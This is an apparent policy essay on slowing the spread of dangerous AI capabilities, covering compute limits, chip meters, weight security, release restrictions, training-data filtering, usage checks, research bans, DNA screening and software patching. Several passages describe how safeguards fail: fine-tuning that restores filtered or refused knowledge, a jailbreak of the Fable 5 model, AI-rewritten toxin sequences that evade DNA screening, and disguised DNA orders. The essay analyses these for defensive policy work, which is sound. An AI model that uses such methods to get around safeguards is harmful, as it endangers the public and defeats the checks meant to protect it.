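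Larsen and colleagues also warn that companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them. At 3-fold progress a year, two years of unused methods would add up to a 9-fold gain, which a company could apply all at once when the limit ended or a thief could take to a competitor. Kaplan raises the same possibility, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Larsen and colleagues would still adopt the limit, because even a temporary delay provides more time and a flawed standard can be improved.

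Another option is to limit how companies divide their compute. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that independent auditors verify what each company uses its chips for, and that capabilities research take no more than a fixed share. In their illustration, this research starts at 64 percent of compute. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. The earlier formula for how long software takes to offset a cut in compute gives a similar result. Software would offset a fall from 64 to 15 percent in 16 months if its efficiency grows 3-fold a year, or in ten months if it grows 6-fold. The true delay could be longer, because fewer experiments would also slow the search for better software.

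This cap works even if each training run takes very little compute, but someone must decide what counts as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI, so the cap would also restrict some safety research. Neither this cap nor a loss limit would affect a developer who hasn't accepted it, so both are much better suited to slowing the leading companies than to keeping existing abilities from small groups.

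### Training spread over many sites

The chips in a training run exchange data constantly, so developers have traditionally trained large models in one place, where inspectors can find the cluster. In the simplest arrangement, each group of chips holds a copy of the model, works on different text, and averages its changes with those of the other groups after every step. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the changes take up about 140 GB. Sending them over a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection would take nearly 19 minutes per step.

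Low-communication methods let each site train alone for many steps before the sites average their results. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers demonstrated one such method, DiLoCo, on a small language model. Eight groups of chips averaged their results only once every 500 steps and trained the model about as well as standard training would. In the example above, this spreads the 19 minutes over 500 steps, or just over two seconds per step. The sites no longer need special cables between them, and a government can't assume that a large training run will take place in one large building.

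Published runs of this kind are still small. In 2024, Prime Intellect coordinated contributors on three continents to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens, which takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Covenant-72B, among the largest known examples, followed in early 2026. Training its 72 billion parameters on roughly 1.1 trillion tokens takes about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is about a twentieth of the EU threshold and 1/200 of 10²⁶. If software efficiency improves 6-fold a year, a run of that size would in two years match what now takes 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

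Such runs need at least as many chips in total as a run in one place, and usually more, because copies that train separately drift apart and averaging them wastes some of the work. The waste grows with the number of sites. Each site also has to hold the whole model while training it, at around 16 bytes per parameter, unless the sites split the model and go back to exchanging data at every step. A 72-billion-parameter model needs more than a terabyte of memory, about as much as a server with eight of the newest data-centre chips provides. A trillion-parameter model would need 16 terabytes at every site. Slow connections and contributors who drop out cause further delays. Large companies also spread training over several of their own data centres, as Google did for its first Gemini models, but inspectors can still find these big buildings, which are connected by fast private links.

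The natural fix is to track chips and customers instead of buildings. Cloud companies already record chip-hours, hardware and network use for billing, and Ansari rates this record-keeping as ready to deploy. Under one proposal he describes, they would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings when the total reaches set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. This works for spread-out training only if companies combine their records across borders, and it doesn't cover chips that a developer owns. Providers would also have to identify a customer's real owners, key staff and purpose, and the combined records would reveal a lot about companies' plans.

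Software that infers what a cluster is doing can be less useful than its accuracy suggests. Ansari reports that classifiers have recognised AI training from power and network data with 95 percent accuracy, across ten model designs. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 large computing jobs are AI training, and that a classifier mislabels 5 percent of the training jobs and 5 percent of the others. It would correctly flag 95 training jobs but also flag 495 other jobs, such as weather models and physics simulations, so about five in six alarms would be false. Accuracy also falls when training is spread over several providers, and nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against people trying to mislead them.

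### Controls built into chips

The location of chips would matter less if each chip had a meter that counted its operations. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware-based mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most, including these meters, are the least mature. Nobody has built a working prototype of such a meter that could resist tampering.

He compares three designs. The first builds on Nvidia's H100, which already counts its own operations. A government could add a limit set by licence. This is the cheapest option and the weakest, because engineers built the counters for debugging and an owner can reach them through the chip's firmware. The second scatters thousands of small security blocks over the chip. Each block reduces an allowance as the chip works and stops the chip when the allowance runs out. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors would use half a percent of an H100's transistors.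 The third puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure, where it checks everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. This design is easier to protect, but the whole system fails if someone defeats that processor, and nobody knows how much the checks would slow the chip.

Ansari cites an estimate that hardware controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to deploy widely. Over those five and a half to eight years, software improving 3-fold a year would cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 420 to 6,600. A compute limit permanently fixed in the hardware would be useless by the time most chips had it. Only an allowance that the owner must renew would solve this problem, because it can shrink as software improves.

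Chips already sold would lack meters, which leaves another gap. If installed computing power kept growing 2.6-fold a year, as it recently has, these chips would make up only about 2 percent of the total four years after meters became standard. But if software efficiency grew 3-fold a year, each old chip still in use could do 81 times as much at the end of those four years as at the start.

How much privacy is lost depends on the design. A meter that reports only a number of operations reveals little, but a guarantee processor has access to every instruction and all the data, including customers' secrets, and a flaw in it would be valuable to spies. Following the model of nuclear inspections, Ansari argues for seals that show tampering instead of chips that nobody can break, but inspectors would have to visit to check the seals.

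Renewable allowances also let their issuer switch off someone else's data centre, which few foreign buyers would welcome. In July 2025, after members of Congress proposed location checks on exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. Mandatory meters would confirm such suspicions and give customers a reason to buy from Huawei, unless an international body issued the allowances and every major chipmaker took part.

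### Smaller chips and gaming cards

As training takes fewer chips, governments can extend their rules to smaller clusters and weaker chips. The threshold in November's remote-access rule is equivalent to about 570 of the strongest chips that China can buy under case-by-case review. If software efficiency tripled every year for three years, restricting the same capability would require lowering the threshold to 21 chips, or three ordinary servers. Officials would then have to examine thousands of small hosting companies, universities and hospitals. That would be expensive but possible, because such servers cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and few firms make them.

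Gaming cards would be harder to control. Jon Peddie Research, a market research firm, counted about 35 million desktop graphics cards shipped in 2024. If someone used a hundred of them for a training run, inspectors would be looking for one card in every 350,000 sold that year. The others belong to gamers, architects, film studios and scientists. Licensing every sale would disrupt a large consumer market to catch a few buyers, who could still use second-hand cards.

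In 2021, Nvidia added a limiter to its gaming cards that halved their speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ether, so that miners would leave more cards for gamers. By May 2022, miners had software that removed the limit completely. They had a financial motive and physical possession of the cards, as anyone training a forbidden model would.

A meter on such cards would also soon be no use for distinguishing training from gaming. In the hundred-card run, each card performs 10²¹ operations in half a year. A gamer who keeps a card just as busy for four hours a day performs about 1.8 × 10²⁰ in the same period, so for now a limit could be set between the two. If software efficiency improves 3-fold a year, that gap closes in about 19 months. There is already no gap for running a finished model, because a 20,000-token answer from a 32-billion-parameter model takes about as much arithmetic as 20 seconds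 of gaming.

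## Which controls do not depend on hardware

A government that can't monitor how every gaming card is used needs other controls. It can try to stop capable models from spreading, check who uses them, restrict research that makes them cheaper, or make harmful acts harder to carry out.

### Keeping model weights secret

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the result of the training run without needing the chips used for it. Developers guard against this by keeping few copies of the weights, limiting which employees and programs can read them, and encrypting them in storage.

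They can also make the weights slow to steal by limiting a data centre's outgoing bandwidth, because a model is much larger than the text it writes. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.5 TB, while a token of text takes about four bytes. A connection limited to one megabyte per second could still send customers 250,000 tokens a second, but copying K3 through it would take 17 days. Efficient software weakens this defence too, by shrinking models. A 32-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter could be copied in four and a half hours.

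Outsiders can't easily judge how well companies protect their weights, since a company may not notice a theft and has little reason to announce one. In one publicly known leak, Meta shared its first Llama model only with approved researchers in February 2023, and someone posted it online within about a week. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) says corporate security is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state.

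Heim and Pilz want governments to encourage or require better security at the companies that train the largest models. Few people oppose better security in principle, but it meets resistance because strict rules slow down researchers who work with the weights every day. Security also does not stop a developer from choosing to publish the weights.

### Delaying or restricting a release

A developer can give a new model to defenders first. Anthropic did this in 2026 with Mythos Preview, the first model to complete Britain's simulated network attack. As Cornelißen explains in *Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic started Project Glasswing on April 7 so that companies and open-source projects could use the model to search important software for flaws. Anthropic kept models of this class out of general release because safeguards lagged behind their abilities, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos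 Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*.

Defenders had about three months with Mythos Preview before Kimi K3, which anyone can download, completed the same attack. Withholding a model also delays imitators, because they can't buy its answers to train on.

Most such decisions are voluntary. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Several companies added safeguards to new models that year because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

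In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict access to two new models. Anthropic had released them on June 9, Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 mostly to vetted organisations, DW reports. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to ensure it complied. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented.

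The government's letter gave no details. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards. The method amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same, that defenders make such requests every day, and that no company can yet prevent every jailbreak. It would accept a legal power to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process based on technical facts.

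The department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had meanwhile scaled back its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Critics quoted in Kitson's *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (2026) argued that the measures held back American companies just as Chinese open-weight models were catching up.

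Those critics somewhat overstated how close the Chinese models were. GLM-5.2, their main example, matched only closed models from before April's big improvements. They were right that an order to one American company can't delay a Chinese one. No public evidence shows that the 18-day suspension prevented any attack, but the suspension showed that a government can take a hosted model away from everyone within hours, which would be impossible with published weights.

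### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

A safeguard for an open-weight model has to be built into the model. Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in place, and a few hundred steps of further training can make it accessible again. Developers may do better by never training the model on the dangerous material.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text on topics close to biological weapons out of training data. They compiled a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on those topics, then flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms. In one version, a small language model then decided which flagged documents to remove from the last stage of training. The stricter version removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of the documents. The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens,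 with and without filtering.

The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the missing material when they had to rate each answer separately. They did better on multiple-choice questions, where a model can sometimes guess the answer from the wording. Their general knowledge didn't noticeably suffer.

The team then attacked the models by training them on the missing material. Filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training withstood. But 305 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the original training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) calculates that someone with suitable data could reverse the safeguard for less than $100.

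O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the harder part. The dataset they used for the attack cost more than $200,000 to make, including its test questions, and real weapons knowledge would be harder to collect than the dataset's fairly harmless material.

Filtering also can't stop a model from using information supplied in its prompt. When the researchers included a relevant passage with each question, the filtered models answered well. A second technique, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, and it blocked this approach. But none of the defences worked against further training combined with supplied passages.

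Later tests have improved the method without changing the basic problem. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing this took an attacker 13 times as much data as undoing unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge after training. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also suppressed medical knowledge while training a one-billion-parameter model on filtered text. Restoring that knowledge took over 20 times as many tokens as after filtering alone.

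If the same twentyfold factor held for the *Deep Ignorance* models, a $50 attack would cost $1,000. If software progress also cut the cost of further training to a third each year, the attack would cost $50 again after about 2.7 years.

Maiwald and colleagues tested data filtering in a case where attackers can easily get the removed data. They trained models to predict the properties of proteins without using viral proteins. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered models improved only 36 percent as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99 percent as much on other proteins. Training on the missing viral families restored the lost ability to predict viral sequences. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 and cost $47 to $79.

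Meta and Google already filter the training data of their open-weight models, and the developers of two large biology models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left out viral data. Leaving it out makes the models less useful to legitimate virologists. Developers could instead confine the dangerous knowledge to a small set of parameters during training, then delete those parameters from the public version and keep a complete version for trusted users.

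Filtering training data works much better for keeping facts out of a model than for keeping skills out. A developer can leave out papers on pathogens and still have a useful model, but attacking a network relies on ordinary programming ability, which no company selling a coding assistant will remove.

### Checking who uses a model

When a company keeps the weights and sells access, it can identify customers, refuse requests, limit use and keep records. Anthropic, for example, stores customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. In October it reorganised its security work programmes into three levels of access, according to Todd in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

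Chatham House would have governments set rules on which requests people can make, how many they can make and through which cloud services, alongside thresholds for training compute. A rival would then have to get around several controls at once. But allies would need to apply the same rules, or customers would go wherever the checks were weakest.

Nationality checks are more intrusive. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies to now consider whether they need them. A passport check can't show whether a foreign user works for a hospital or an intelligence service, and a determined user can use someone else's identity.

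The same difficulty affects measures against distillation. The fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's complaint about three Chinese companies averaged about 670 exchanges each, no more than a busy programmer might make. A cap on exchanges per account would have to be very low to stop distillation. At that rate, DeepSeek's 800,000 training examples would take about 1,200 accounts, and the 5,000 answers that the Shanghai researchers selected would take eight. Companies therefore have to look for links between accounts, such as shared payment details or similar questions.

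Developers can also hide a model's full reasoning and show only a summary. An imitator who copies the model's outputs then gets the answers without the worked solutions, which are more valuable for training. This also prevents customers from checking how the model reached its answers.

Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.5 is the best sign that these defences have an effect, though the new chip rule was also a problem for the company at the time. American companies and the White House want tighter defences, while China's government defends distillation.

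Strict checks can also drive away honest customers. Kitson reports that Coinbase and Shopify use Chinese open-weight models and that the head of the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic to DeepSeek, mainly to save money. Identity checks and unexpected suspensions would give other companies another reason to switch.

### Limiting research on efficiency

A more drastic option is to slow software progress itself. Scher and three colleagues at MIRI propose this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which includes a complete draft treaty. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitors those above 10²² FLOP, and moves every cluster larger than 16 H100s into supervised buildings.

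More efficient software would soon make those limits ineffective. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, the 16-chip limit would have to drop to one chip in about two and a half years to give the same protection. Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden advances like the transformer, and about other kinds of AI that might need far less hardware from the start.

The proposed treaty would restrict research on making general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, on training outside monitored facilities, and on better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal. An international body would decide which restricted projects to prohibit and which only to monitor, and could change the boundary later.

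Governments have restricted knowledge before. Since 1946, US law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone creates it, and a 1951 law lets the government stop inventors from publishing patents. But a bomb-maker who learns a nuclear secret still has to find uranium or plutonium, while someone who reads about a more efficient training method may already own a suitable computer. Cryptography is the closer comparison, and the US government gave up treating it as a weapon in 1996.

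Companies can do a weaker version of this by not publishing. Scher thinks secrecy could limit outsiders to what the open-source community knows, perhaps several months behind the frontier. The secrecy wouldn't last, since many of these secrets are small ideas that an employee can take to a new job.

### Whether anyone could enforce a research ban

Eight H100s would have been enough for about half of the innovations Barnett studied, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance and expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most useful against secret projects. One model for rewarding whistleblowers is the US securities regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For known companies, Scher prefers AI systems that review code and alert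 human inspectors only when they find something suspicious.

A research ban is more feasible because few people would need to be covered. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, and most would obey the law. He informally guesses that a ban would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of what it was. If progress slowed in proportion, then at 10 percent of the effort, a threefold annual efficiency gain would fall to about 12 percent, and a tenfold saving would take 21 years instead of two. Both the guess and the assumption of proportionality are weak, but they show how a ban could slow progress without catching everyone.

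AI systems that can do research could undo this advantage. A secret project that had them would need only chips, not rare human experts, and copies of a model don't report the project to outsiders.

Hardware controls could support a research ban. Inspectors could check every large training run for unfamiliar methods, which would expose any group that used a secret discovery on a monitored cluster. This would work for methods that are useful only at large scale, but not for one that needs only a few hidden chips, which is the discovery that matters most for hardware controls. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) likewise describes workable ways to check data centre activity, but predicts that technical and political barriers will block agreement on some other AI activities.

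The treaty would greatly restrict scientific freedom. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and Scher warns that governments could misuse the methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate work. It is also unclear whether American law would allow these restrictions. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether such secrecy violates free speech.

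MIRI answers that the present course is more dangerous for freedom, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligent AI. That is a serious argument for anyone who expects superintelligence soon. It gives little reason to accept such intrusion if one mainly worries about misuse by small groups and also values the cheaper medical tools and lower energy use that efficiency research brings. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in 2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

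### Screening DNA orders

Governments can control something else an attacker needs instead of the model. A person who wants to build a virus from a computer design usually has to order DNA from a company that makes it. The company can check each order against a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and investigate the buyer if it finds a match. This screening works the same way whether the design came from an AI model, a textbook or a colleague.

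Many leading suppliers of synthetic DNA already screen orders voluntarily, but attackers can disguise theirs. In a test described in 2024, MIT researchers asked 38 companies for disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 shipped them. Splitting a sequence between suppliers makes detection even harder, because each company sees only a harmless-looking piece.

AI provides another way around the check. A Microsoft-led team reported in 2025 that AI tools could rewrite the sequences of known toxins so that screening software often missed them. After an update, the software caught about 97 percent of the variants most likely to work. The few percent it missed still matter because an attacker can keep trying.

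Screening DNA orders is much less effective while it is optional. A company that screens bears the cost and may lose customers to one that doesn't, so a legal duty on all suppliers would help. A 2024 US framework applied only to buyers with federal funding. Researchers reasonably worry about delays and false alarms, and small suppliers reasonably worry about the expense. Laboratories can also buy machines that make DNA in-house, so those machines need built-in checks. But there are far fewer DNA suppliers than owners of gaming graphics cards, and better AI software doesn't let anyone grow a virus without physical material.

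### Repairing software faster

The equivalent for cyber attacks is fixing flaws before attackers use them. AI has made these flaws much easier to find. On CyberGym, an academic test, language models found under 20 percent of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

People then have to confirm each flaw, report it, write a fix and get users to install it. By October, Anthropic had collected more than 29,000 possible flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand.

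The next steps have gone even more slowly. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in November the security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by its models. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, the people who look after each program. Only about 4 percent of these flaws had a recorded fix seven months after Glasswing began, which is about as long as open-weight models take to catch up.

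According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings since September but just 15 fixes. At that pace, clearing the reported flaws would take more than 50 years.

The real situation is better than the ledger indicates because, as Cornelißen points out, it leaves out the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products. Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. Large companies with paid engineers seem to have used their head start, while many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers.

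Some of those volunteers asked Anthropic to slow down, according to eWeek. They also have to deal with reports that turn out to be wrong or unimportant. Anthropic's newer scanning service leaves more checking to maintainers. VulnCheck notes that the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports because they did not describe vulnerabilities.

Publishing a software patch endangers anyone who hasn't installed it, because open-weight models can turn published fixes into attacks. Few people object to faster patching, but companies that rely on free software have been slow to pay for its maintenance. Funding maintainers, helping them write and test patches, and automating updates would now probably do more good than reporting another thousand flaws.

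### Non-proliferation or adaptation

Heim and Pilz's "critical period", the time before a new ability spreads, can serve as an adaptation period, but only if developers tell governments what their models can do and someone starts preparing defenses. If defenders need 12 months to prepare and the ability spreads after six, attackers have six months to use it before the defenses are ready.

Non-proliferation is meant to delay the spread of an ability through secrecy, restricted releases and limits on research or chips. Adaptation is meant to shorten the time needed to prepare for it. In this example, either delaying the spread by three months or preparing three months faster would cut the opening from six months to three. But each new ability has to be delayed separately, and a single company can end the delay by publishing its model's weights. Better screening or faster repair also helps against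 the next model and against attackers who don't use AI.

That makes adaptation the better long-term choice where a defence exists. Scher and colleagues object that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may permanently favour attackers, and that even where defenders eventually gain the advantage, attackers may have it first. Heim and Pilz similarly would prepare for most abilities to spread, but would have governments watch early for those that are inherently hard to defend against and be ready to delay them substantially. Adaptation also offers little protection against an AI that nobody can control.

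It is hard to know early enough which abilities are of that kind. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", in which governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act too soon, or leave people exposed if they wait for proof. Repairing software and screening DNA are useful even if the warnings prove exaggerated, so governments can start on them before the evidence is complete. A ban on research is much harder to justify on incomplete evidence.

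### What still works after the weights are public

Publishing a model removes some of these options immediately and leaves others untouched.

| Measure | Effect on a model that anyone can download |
|---|---|
| Weight security and release restrictions | None, though they can still delay the next model |
| Filtered training data | Some, until someone with suitable data retrains the model |
| Identity checks | Only on people who use a copy hosted by a company |
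| Measures against distillation | None, because anyone can use the model as a teacher |
| Limits on efficiency research | May delay smaller versions that run on cheaper hardware |
| DNA synthesis screening | Full effect |
| Software repair | Full effect, and defenders can use the model too |

Websites that host models can delete a dangerous one, which might deter casual users, but they can't delete copies people have already downloaded. Cloud companies can still refuse to run the model for suspicious customers. This matters most for the largest models, such as Kimi K3, because few private users own a machine that can run them. It will matter less as smaller models reach the same ability. Screening orders to DNA suppliers and securing the world's software are the two measures that keep their full effect wherever the model runs.
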